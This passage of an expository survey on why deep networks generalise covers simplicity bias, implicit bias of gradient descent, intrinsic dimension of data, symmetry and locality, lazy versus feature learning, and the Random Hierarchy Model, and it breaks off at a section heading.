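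A learner with a soft bias can fit noise and still choose a simple rule when one fits. Random labels in ten categories for 50,000 photographs contain about 166,000 bits of information, and hardly any such labelling has a much shorter description, so a rule that fits them must be about as long. The bound then allows a gap of 107 points, which is appropriate because random labels offer nothing to generalise. True labels can have a much shorter rule. In a 2021 sequel, Zhang and colleagues said that any good measure must distinguish natural from random labels, and compressed size meets that requirement.

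Wilson also shows the same behavior in models other than neural networks. His polynomial of order 150 fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, fitted CIFAR-10 without error after he altered some of the labels, and its accuracy on new photographs declined gradually as he altered more.

The other observation is double descent, which Belkin and colleagues made widely known in 2019, though Wilson traces it to at least 1989. As a model gains parameters, its error on new inputs first falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data, then falls again. The second fall seemed strange because extra parameters were supposed to make overfitting worse.

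A small linear model illustrates the mechanism. To output 1 for a training input whose only feature is 0.1, it needs a weight of 10, so raising that feature by 0.1 in a new input changes the output by 1. If the training input also has a second feature with the value 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit it, the smallest being about 0.10 and 0.99. With these weights, the same change in the first feature moves the output by only 0.01. At the peak of the error curve, there is roughly one solution. Beyond the peak, the extra parameters create many solutions, and a preference for small weights can select a stable one.

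The number of parameters is a poor measure of how complicated the learned rule is. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that generalised best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks often learn more compressible rules, but he regards the reason as an open question.

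### Why random parameters tend to give simple rules

Ordinary network training doesn't penalize long programs, so the preference for simple rules must come from somewhere else. One possible source is the mapping from parameters to rules, since many parameter settings produce the same rule and some rules have far more settings than others.

A single unit with two binary inputs outputs yes if $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b > 0$. If each of the three parameters is −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, few enough to check by hand. Twelve always output no and 4 always output yes. Eleven other rules, such as "both inputs" or "the first but not the second", have one setting each, and "exactly one of the two" has none. The two constant rules therefore take up 59% of the settings, although there are 16 possible rules. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* applied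 the same exhaustive counting to a unit with seven binary inputs and about 17 million settings.

Researchers have to sample the parameters of deeper networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this and found that the probability $P(f)$ of drawing a rule $f$ at random has an upper limit that falls exponentially with the rule's complexity $K(f)$, roughly as $2^{-aK(f)+b}$. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews later work that extends the finding to transformers.

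A correlation between simplicity and good performance doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied how strongly networks prefer simple rules. They used seven binary features, which give 128 inputs, and measured a rule's complexity by how well a compression method shrinks the list of its 128 answers. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ rules that fit the training data did no better than chance. Networks with small random initial weights did well on simple target rules. Networks with initial weights eight times as spread out had a weaker preference for simplicity and did significantly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

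The weaker preference for simple rules still made the simplest ones about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average rule. It failed because the number of rules with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each of them has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel, and simple and complex rules have similar total probabilities. If the preference is much weaker than that, complex rules hold most of the total probability because there are so many more of them.

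Mingard and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training without simulating it. A rule with error rate $\epsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so a rule that is wrong 10% of the time fits 64 examples only about once in 850 tries. They multiplied this probability by the share of random parameter settings that produce rules of each complexity, and the result came close to the mix of rules that gradient descent found. They also saw accuracy fall on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as they increased the spread of the initial weights. This is weaker evidence than the successful predictions, because the spread also affects how gradient descent proceeds, so changing it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference.

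Random parameters can also favour rules that are too simple to be useful. In the 27-setting example, the most common rule ignores its inputs. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses an extreme case it calls "neural heat death", where the function that always outputs zero dominates even though other functions fit the data much better.

### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent favors some solutions over others. In the linear model with two features, it reaches the solution with the smallest weights if the weights start at zero, because each step changes them in proportion to the input's features. When a flat border can separate two groups of points, gradient descent converges to the border with the largest margin, the one furthest from the nearest points. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) reviews these results and treats the large margin as a form of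 simplicity.

It also learns some parts of a rule before others. In a linear model with squared error, one can split the remaining error into independent components, and after $t$ steps component $i$ has shrunk by the factor

$$(1 - \eta \lambda_i)^t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ depends on the features and the data. With $\eta = 0.1$, a component with $\lambda = 1$ has practically vanished after 100 steps, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ still has 90% of its size. Very wide networks behave approximately like this too. Their large $\lambda_i$ usually belong to components that vary slowly across the input space, so the network learns the broad trend first and fine wiggles late. This is spectral bias, a term from a 2019 paper by Rahaman and colleagues.

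Observations of ordinary networks are consistent with this picture. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in which a linear classifier could explain a nonlinear network's predictions early in training. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Neither result shows whether the final rule is simple because the network learned simple patterns first, since a network trained until it fits every example may eventually learn the fine details too.

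### Experiments that replace gradient descent with guessing

Researchers can test whether a network's preference for some solutions over others comes from its architecture or from gradient descent by removing gradient descent. Guess and Check draws random parameters until it finds a network that fits all the training examples. If such networks generalise as well as those trained by gradient descent, the preference comes from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they did, and Wilson relies partly on this result to argue that respectable generalisation doesn't require the optimiser's biases.

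Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison was unfair to gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had started training from unusually large weights. These made the network's outputs so large that the loss was almost zero as soon as the network classified all the examples correctly, and training practically stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with sixteen images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large weights, gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. From standard initial weights it reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing hardly changed. Wider networks improved accuracy with gradient descent but had little effect with guessing. Deeper networks were less accurate with both methods, so Peleg and Hein attributed that effect to the architecture.

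In a simplified setting, gradient descent provably outperforms Guess and Check in some cases. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies how to recover a matrix from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. The true matrix is simple because it has low rank. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 1 has 10,000 entries but only 199 free numbers. The learner represents its guess as a product of several matrices, like a network whose layers are linear. As the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. This is likely because the entries of such a product become nearly independent, so the measured sums carry no information about the others, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. But with more layers, guessing improves until it is perfect, presumably because long products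 of random matrices are close to rank 1. Gradient descent did well throughout.

Random guessing is infeasible on larger datasets, since a random labelling matches 600 images in ten categories once in $10^{600}$ tries. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) instead used a method from statistical physics. It walks randomly through the parameter settings and penalizes each combination of training and test accuracy whenever it visits it, which makes repeat visits less likely. Once it visits all combinations equally often, the accumulated penalties indicate how many settings have each combination. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each of them +1 or −1. The table gives the results for the smallest network. The error ratio is the error of a typical random network that fits the data, divided by the error after gradient descent.

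| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: gradient descent | Error ratio | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes with more data, but this is less certain than the shrinking gap in accuracy suggests. On MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, though any gap narrows as both accuracies approach 100%. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) for all three architectures.

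They offer it as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein with *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), which reports the opposite result on larger datasets. In that study, typical networks with a low training loss generally did better than trained ones, especially among narrow networks. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), the first version of the study, describes experiments on networks with up to a million parameters.

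The architecture clearly contributes something, because random networks that fit 30 images in ten categories got nearly three times as many new images right as expected by chance. Gradient descent roughly doubled that number, so its own bias also appears to matter when examples are scarce. All of these networks were much smaller than modern ones.

### "Simple" depends on the language

Any rule is short in a language that has a one-letter word for it. A critic can therefore object that a preference for simple rules is just a preference for whatever the chosen language expresses briefly. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. A compiler can translate between two programming languages, so the length of the shortest program for a rule differs between them by at most the length of the compiler. Wilson puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible compared with typical datasets.

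The reply works for large datasets. Adding a kilobyte to the 100,000-bit rule raises the gap for ImageNet from 16.5 to 17.1 points. With 1,000 examples, however, an extra kilobyte would push the gap above 100 points, so the choice of language could determine the result. In the experiment with 128 inputs, a complete list of a rule's answers takes only 128 bits, much less than a kilobyte. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which is reassuring for that experiment but doesn't show that the choice of language is unimportant in general.

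Which rules are simple for a network depends on its architecture. Shuffling the pixels of all photographs in the same random way doesn't change how well a fully connected network with random initial weights learns, because it treats all pixel positions alike. But it makes the task much harder for a convolutional network, because neighbouring pixels are no longer related. Saying that networks prefer simple rules is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it specifies the architecture.

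### Concepts without a short rule

A preference for simplicity doesn't help if the true rule is complicated. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding all learned rules above a fixed complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the networks typically couldn't fit even the training data. They also replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, and the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. A soft bias still lets a network learn a complex rule from enough data, but by the bound above, a rule ten times as long needs about ten times as many examples for the same guarantee. A strong preference for simple features can also make a network favour an easy cue over the intended concept.

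The shortest good rule for "dog" is probably not short in any elementary sense when written in terms of raw pixels, though its exact length is hard to determine. A linear rule weighs each pixel value separately. A general quadratic rule also considers every pair of values, so for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values it has about 11 billion coefficients, and a million examples can't determine them all. A preference for smooth or low-order functions of the pixels is therefore too weak to explain how networks recognise dogs. The rule must also use regularities that photographs have and arbitrary points in the input space lack.

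## Regularities in natural data that reduce what must be learned

Natural data, and the labels people give them, have several regularities that arbitrary points and labels lack. Labels rarely change between almost identical inputs, and photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts allow. Moving a dog to another part of a picture does not change its label. Neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones, and changes along many directions in the input space do not affect the label. These regularities all lower the sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error, but by very different amounts, and none seems to be enough alone.

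### Smoothness

If the target function has $s$ bounded derivatives in $d$ dimensions, the error can fall as $P^{-s/d}$, where $P$ is the number of training examples. Halving the error with four times the data therefore requires $s = d/2$, which is 25 derivatives in 50 dimensions and 75,264 in the space of 224 × 224 colour photographs.

Kernel methods are the standard tool for exploiting smoothness. They predict the output for a new input $x$ as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs,

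$$f(x) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{P} a_\nu K(x_\nu, x),$$

where training sets the weights $a_\nu$ but not the similarity function $K$ (the kernel). As Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, explains, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{P}$ or better if the target is smooth enough for the kernel. With the usual kernels, which depend only on the distance between two inputs, "smooth enough" again means a number of derivatives proportional to $d$.

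The reason is that the target has too many components, which also ruled out general quadratic rules for photographs. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, $P$ examples are enough for a kernel method to learn roughly the first $P$ components, from broad to fine. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would therefore be enough for all the linear components but only 1% of the quadratic ones. The same limit applies to the spectral bias of very wide networks.

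This count is too pessimistic for photographs, because they are not spread evenly over anything.

### Low intrinsic dimension

The ISOMAP image collection consists of 698 pictures of the same sculpted face. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. But only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface in that space. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold if every small piece of it is approximately flat, as a small piece of the Earth's surface is. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data in general lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

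If the hypothesis is true, the sample complexity depends on the intrinsic dimension $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ of the manifold instead of on $d$. The learner benefits even without knowing the manifold, because the distance to the nearest of $P$ examples shrinks as $P^{-1/d_{\mathcal{M}}}$, which is $1/P$ for the one-dimensional curve.

Researchers usually estimate $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ from the distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the number of data points in it if the data lie on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by $2^{d_{\mathcal{M}}}$ in general. The TwoNN method, which Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, describes and extends, needs only each point's two nearest neighbours, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the data are equally dense throughout this small region, the nearest neighbour is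 equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The probability that it lies within a distance $r_2/t$ is the smaller ball's share of the volume, so

$$\Pr(r_2/r_1 > t) = t^{-d_{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.014 in fifty dimensions. A related method, maximum likelihood estimation, uses $k$ neighbours at distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$:

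$$\hat{d}(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

For three neighbours at distances of 90, 95 and 100, the estimated dimension is 12.8. Noise can inflate such estimates, just as a rough sheet of paper looks three-dimensional under a microscope. Doimo's extension, Gride, compares more distant neighbours to estimate the dimension at scales larger than the noise.

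### Estimates for images

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied maximum likelihood estimation to well-known image datasets, with $k$ between 3 and 20. The last column of the table is the factor $2^{d_{\mathcal{M}}}$ by which the dataset would have to grow to halve the distance to the nearest example.

| Dataset | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Data needed to halve the distance |
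|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 7–13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22–37 | 4.2 million to $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ times |
| ImageNet | 26–43 | 67 million to $8.8 \times 10^{12}$ times |

Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues checked the estimation method on artificial photographs. They used a generative adversarial network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and they fixed all but ten of the numbers so that the pictures could vary in at most ten independent ways. The estimates were close to ten.

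They then trained ResNet-18 to tell artificial pictures of basenjis from artificial pictures of beagles. When the pictures had more free numbers (16, 32, 64 or 128), the network needed more training pictures to reach the same error. Varying the picture size from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little or no difference. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because they enlarged the pictures by repeating pixels, which adds dimensions to the input space but no information.

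The link between intrinsic dimension and difficulty is weaker for real photographs. CIFAR-100, a variant of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, has a slightly lower estimated intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracies that Pope and colleagues list are 93.5% for CIFAR-100 and 99.4% for CIFAR-10. Intrinsic dimension depends only on the inputs, so it doesn't reflect how finely the labels divide them.

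Even the lowest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension implies that learning needs a great deal of data. Petrini puts the dimension at around fifty and notes that the roughly $10^7$ photographs in the full collection are far too few to sample such a space well. Smoothness in the target function helps, but not enough. With 43 dimensions and two derivatives, halving the error would still take about three million times as much data. Favero adds that kernel methods with a fixed similarity function already exploit both smoothness and low intrinsic dimension, yet they often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. Deep networks must therefore exploit something else as well.

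### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates of intrinsic dimension vary between methods, sometimes widely. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods. Their estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7 for the pictures of the sculpted face, which supposedly have dimension three, and from 7.9 to 84.7 for MNIST images of the digit 1. Most of the estimates are much closer together than these extremes, but published figures for the same dataset still differ. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates of around 50 for CIFAR-10, about twice the highest value from Pope and colleagues.

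Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the popular neighbour-based methods underestimate high dimensions, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. For this reason, researchers often treat the estimates as lower bounds. Many studies that apply these methods to the layers of a network report that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, and they interpret this as a sign of how the network forms abstractions. But Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise. Nearly all layers stretch distances by at most some factor $L$, so they map a ball of radius $r$ into a ball of radius $Lr$. The second ball contains at least as much of the data as the first, and as $r$ approaches zero, the constant factor $L$ no longer affects the dimension. They conclude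 that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

The proof is convincing, but it concerns infinitely small balls, whereas the estimates are calculated from the distances between a limited number of data points. If a layer magnifies variation that was too small to show up at that scale, the estimate will rise. The rise may therefore reflect a real change in the data at the scale available to a learner with a million examples, even though the dimension in the mathematical sense has not risen.

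The data may lie on several manifolds rather than one. Schulte and Rügamer cite a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues, which found that images from different categories seem to lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. This version of the hypothesis seems natural for photographs, since there is no obvious way to turn a photograph of a dog gradually into one of a truck while keeping every step realistic. Schulte and Rügamer's proof also applies to this version, one manifold at a time.

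### Estimates for language

Text is a sequence of separate tokens, so the manifold hypothesis only makes sense for the vectors that a language model assigns to it. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vectors that four language models assign to single tokens before any processing. They counted how many other tokens lay within a radius $r$ of each token. The slope of this count against $r$, on logarithmic scales, gives the local dimension, which was about 53 near the "#" token in GPT-2. The slope should stay constant on a manifold without sharp bends, so they rejected the hypothesis at tokens where the slope changed significantly. They found many of these tokens in all four models, often fragments of words. In GPT-2, the local dimensions clustered around at least three values.

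This result reveals little about whole sentences. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts it for single tokens but reports that representations in later layers, which depend on the surrounding text, do lie on a low-dimensional manifold. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) tracked language models' representations during reasoning problems and estimated that they have 20 to 25 dimensions, regardless of subject or model size. That is similar to the figures for photographs, but the objection by Schulte and Rügamer applies if the estimates rest on neighbour distances. The two researchers also tested three language models on 10,000 Wikipedia passages and again found that the estimated dimension rises in the early layers, which the true dimension cannot do.

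### Symmetry and data augmentation

Shifting a photograph of a dog ten pixels to the left gives a different point in the input space but the same label. The label is invariant to shifts, and a learner that uses this invariance can treat all shifted versions of a photograph as one. The shifts form a group, which is a set of transformations where combining any two or undoing one gives another transformation in the set. A 224 × 224 image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 possible shifts, if pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge.

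One labelled photograph can stand in for at most 50,176 photographs in this way, so the saving is at most the size of the group. Favero cites a proof by Bietti and colleagues that kernel methods can achieve a saving of this size. The saving is a large constant factor, but it does not change the exponent of the learning curve. On a fifty-dimensional surface, 50,176 times the data would bring the nearest example only 19% closer. Counting coordinates also shows that the gain is limited, since ignoring the dog's horizontal and vertical position removes only two of the fifty.

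Convolutional networks have this symmetry built in, because they apply the same weights at every position. If $T$ is a shift and $f$ a convolutional layer, then $f(Tx) = T f(x)$, so a shifted input gives a shifted output. Averaging over all positions, as ResNet-50 does before its readout, then removes the position. (In practice the invariance is only approximate, partly because the network skips positions when it shrinks the grid.)

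Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained single-layer networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. They trained the networks on the sixteen even numbers, which end in 0, and tested them on the sixteen odd numbers, which end in 1. A fully connected network copied all the training numbers correctly but only 12% of the test numbers. The last input was always zero during training, so gradient descent never changed the weights attached to it. A convolutional network copied all the test numbers correctly because it applied the same weights to the last digit that it had learned from the other four.

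Data augmentation teaches a network a symmetry without building it in. The training program transforms each photograph at random and keeps the label. For example, Kaiming He and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on random crops and mirror images. A 256 × 256 photograph of a dog contains 33 × 33 = 1,089 different crops of 224 × 224 pixels, or 2,178 with their mirror images, but these add far less information than 2,178 new photographs would because they all show the same dog in the same pose. Augmentation works for transformations that are hard to build into a network, such as changes in colour, but it only encourages invariance near the training photographs and does not guarantee it elsewhere. Whether a symmetry is built in or taught by augmentation, somebody has to know it in advance, and a wrong choice does damage. Mirroring images of letters, for example, would train a network to label a "d"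 as a "b".

### Why local deformations can save far more

A shift moves the whole picture, while a deformation can move its parts separately, such as one ear up a little and a paw to the left. Like a shift, a deformation usually leaves the label unchanged. Suppose we divide a photograph into 7 × 7 = 49 blocks, and each block can stay where it is or move by one pixel in any of eight directions. Each block then has nine options, which gives $9^{49}$, or about $6 \times 10^{46}$, versions of the photograph. The number of deformations grows exponentially with the number of blocks, whereas the number of shifts grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

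The count is only an illustration, because realistic deformations are smooth, while blocks that moved independently would tear the picture at their borders. But Favero reports that for local shifts, which approximate deformations, the reduction in examples needed can be exponential. Each block has two coordinates, its horizontal and vertical displacement, which makes 98 for the whole photograph. That is more than double the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues for the dimension of all of ImageNet, which suggests that their estimates miss much of this fine variation.

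No standard network is exactly invariant to deformations. To measure how close a network comes, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, use the relative sensitivity

$$R_f = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x + \eta) - f(x)\|^2},$$

where $\tau$ is a random smooth deformation that moves each pixel by about one position, and $\eta$ is random noise that changes the image by the same total amount. A low value means that the output responds less to deformations than to other changes of the same size. In earlier experiments that they cite, the architectures with the lowest relative sensitivity also classified images best. This is only a correlation, but the best architectures were often not stable to deformations before training. They became so during training, which suggests that networks can learn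 this invariance from examples.

However, small deformations don't explain all the variation among images of the same category. Slightly displacing the pixels in an image of a poodle does not produce a greyhound, nor does it turn a front view of a dog into a view from behind.

### Locality

In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly related and distant ones much less so, and many useful features, such as edges and patches of fur, are small. In the simplest local model, the target function is a sum of contributions from small patches:

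$$f(x) = \sum_i g(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ contains the $t$ pixel values of patch $i$. A learner that assumes this form only has to learn $g$, a function of $t$ variables, so its error can fall as $P^{-s/t}$ instead of $P^{-s/d}$. For 3 × 3 patches of a grey image, $t$ is 9. With no assumption about $g$ except a limited slope ($s = 1$), halving the error takes $2^9 = 512$ times as much data, whether the image is 32 or 224 pixels wide. In colour, the same patch has 27 values and the factor rises to 134 million, so even small patches need help from the other regularities.

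Convolutional networks exploit locality by connecting each unit only to a small patch. Favero showed that, in the limit of infinite width, such networks can escape the curse of dimensionality if the target function is local, because they adapt to its spatial scale. Restricting the units to patches changes the exponent. Sharing the weights across positions adds only the constant-factor gain from shift symmetry, since a 224 × 224 image contains 49,284 patches of 3 × 3 pixels from which to learn the same $g$.

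A sum over small patches describes a dog poorly because it mostly ignores how the patches are arranged. If we cut a photograph into squares and shuffle them, the sum hardly changes, because only the patches that cross a cut are affected. To check that the eyes are above the nose, a patch would have to include both. If that takes 100 × 100 pixels, with three color values per pixel, the patch has 30,000 values, and the curse of dimensionality applies again. Deep networks avoid this by combining small patches into larger parts over many layers, which requires the concept itself to have a hierarchical structure.

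### A few relevant directions

Some targets depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs:

$$f(x) = g(Ax),$$

where $A$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Here the inputs themselves may fill all $d$ dimensions. The pixels in the corners of a photograph vary a great deal, for instance, but often have nothing to do with the label. If the learner knew $A$, it would face a problem in only $k$ dimensions. It has to find $A$ from the examples, and whether a network can do so depends on how it trains.

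In lazy training, the parameters $\theta$ stay so close to their random initial values $\theta_0$ that the network is almost a linear function of them:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

In very wide networks, tiny changes to a huge number of parameters can add up to a large change in the output. Training then only reweights features that were fixed at random before the network saw any data, and the network is equivalent to a kernel method whose similarity function is the neural tangent kernel. In feature learning, the parameters move a long way and the features change to suit the data. This can be achieved by starting from small weights or, in a network with $H$ units per layer, by dividing the output by $H$ instead of $\sqrt{H}$. A unit can then turn its weights towards the directions that matter.

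Suppose the inputs are 1,000 independent random numbers and the label is a cubic function of a single weighted sum of them. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike, so it cannot favor the relevant one. To learn the cubic part, it needs enough examples for all of the roughly 170 million cubic components in the space. In general, the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial of degree $\ell$ in $d$ inputs grows as $d^\ell$.

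For shallow networks that learn features, Cornacchia and Massoulié review results in which the number of examples grows as $d^{\mathcal{I}}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\mathcal{I}$ depends on the target. If the label tends to rise with the relevant weighted sum, $\mathcal{I}$ is 1. Even the first steps of gradient descent then point in roughly the right direction, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. Other targets have no such trend. For example, if the label is the product of three out of a thousand random ±1 bits, no single bit helps predict it, so the exponent is higher and much of the advantage disappears.

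These results assume unstructured inputs. Cornacchia and Massoulié study inputs that are noisy copies of a few hidden variables, as thousands of genes might be if they followed a handful of biological programs. Each hidden variable $s_i$ is +1 or −1, each input in its cluster equals $s_i$ times a random number, and the label can be any function of the hidden variables. They prove that a two-layer network trained with a simplified form of gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows only as $\log^2 d$, so going from a thousand inputs to a million multiplies it by four. The proof requires the number of hidden variables to stay small and the combined signal to grow in proportion to $d$. With that much signal, copying the label of the nearest example would also work. The squared distance between two examples is larger when their hidden variables differ than when they match, by an amount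 proportional to $d$, while random fluctuations are only of order $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can exploit redundant inputs, but not that exploiting them requires feature learning.

A fixed matrix $A$ is also too rigid for objects whose position varies, because the weighted sums that respond to a dog on the left of the picture respond differently to a dog on the right. Favero also argues that such models do not explain why depth helps.

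### When feature learning does worse

Feature learning can be worse than lazy training. Petrini and colleagues found that very wide, fully connected networks had lower test errors on three standard image datasets when they trained lazily than when they learned features.

Their explanation begins with a simpler problem, in which two-layer networks learn random functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Let $\nu_t$ be the smoothness of the target, roughly its number of derivatives. The squared error falls as $P^{-\beta}$, with

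$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \frac{\min\{2(d-1) + 2,\; 2\nu_t\}}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{\min\{(d-1) + 3,\; 2\nu_t\}}{d-1}.$$

For rough targets, $2\nu_t$ is the smaller term in both formulas, so the two methods improve at the same rate. For very smooth targets, lazy training improves faster. If the target is constant and $d$ is 5, the exponent is 2.5 for lazy training and 1.75 for feature learning, so ten times the data reduces the error by a factor of about 316 with lazy training and 56 with feature learning.

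The difference arises because feature learning concentrates the units on a small number of directions, at most about one per training example. Each unit $\max(0, \theta \cdot x)$ has a kink where it switches on, so a sum of a few units is visibly bumpy. Lazy training keeps the units spread over all directions, so their kinks average out to a smooth function. Concentrating the units helps if only a few directions matter, but hurts if the target varies smoothly in all of them.

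The formulas do not apply directly to photographs. Lazy training has the better exponent only if $\nu_t$ exceeds $(d+2)/2$, which for the 3,072 pixel values of CIFAR-10 would mean more than 1,500 derivatives. Petrini and colleagues argue that image labels vary smoothly as an image is deformed, and that a fully connected network cannot represent this smoothness with a few units. Their measurements fit this account, since relative sensitivity to deformations was consistently lower after lazy training than after feature learning. The effect is reversed in modern convolutional networks, which benefit from learning features and become more stable to deformations as they learn them. Petrini and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

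## Building a concept from reusable parts

A dog consists of a head, a body and limbs. The head consists of ears, eyes, a nose and a mouth, and these consist of edges and textures. Each part comes in several versions, any of which can belong to a dog. With ten versions each of the ears, eyes, nose and mouth, 40 parts can form 10,000 different heads, so a learner that recognises the parts and knows how they combine doesn't need to see most of the heads.

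Petrini uses a similar description of a dog to motivate a theory of how networks exploit such hierarchies. The ears and noses in the training photographs aren't labeled, so the network has to learn which parts are interchangeable from the label "dog" alone. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied how many examples this takes in the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial task whose parts and rules the researchers control completely.

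### The Random Hierarchy Model

An input in this model is a sequence of symbols, which represent small features such as edges. The model generates the sequence from the class downwards. Each of the $n_c$ classes has $m$ interchangeable versions, each a group of $s$ high-level symbols. Each high-level symbol also has $m$ versions, each a group of $s$ symbols one level down, and so on for $L$ levels. The model picks one of the $m$ versions at random every time. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols.

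The rules that assign versions to symbols are also random, but they are drawn only once and then stay fixed. No group can be a version of two symbols, so every input belongs to exactly one class.

The finished sequence has $d = s^L$ symbols. Generating it takes one choice at the top, $s$ choices at the next level, $s^2$ at the one after, and $(d-1)/(s-1)$ in total. The number of possible inputs is therefore

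$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues illustrate the model with two classes, three levels, groups of two, and three versions of everything. Each input has eight symbols and results from seven choices, so there are $2 \times 3^7 = 4{,}374$ possible inputs, although a complete list of the rules has only 24 entries. For deep networks, they found that the number of examples needed is approximately

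$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L,$$

which gives $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ examples, or 1.2% of the inputs. The law only holds for large $m$, so 54 is a rough indication at best.

With more levels, the gap between the number of possible inputs and the number of examples needed becomes much larger. With eight classes, six levels, groups of two, eight versions of everything and eight symbols per level, each input has 64 symbols, and there are $8 \times 8^{63} \approx 6 \times 10^{57}$ possible inputs. The law predicts that a deep network needs $8 \times 8^6 = 2{,}097{,}152$ examples. (Both numbers come from the formulas, not from a training run.) Adding a seventh level would double the length of the input and square the number of possible inputs, but it would multiply the number of examples by only eight. In general, $P^* = n_c\, d^{\ln m / \ln s}$, which grows as a power of the input length $d$ and equals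 $8d^3$ in this case.

This example lacks most of the regularities that make photographs easier to learn. The rules use all 64 possible pairs of symbols at each level, so every sequence of 64 symbols is a valid input and the data have no low-dimensional structure. Changing a single symbol can change the class, so the class does not vary smoothly with the input, and it depends on all 64 positions instead of a few directions. A hierarchy of parts can therefore be enough to escape the curse of dimensionality without these other regularities.

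### How the class label reveals interchangeable parts

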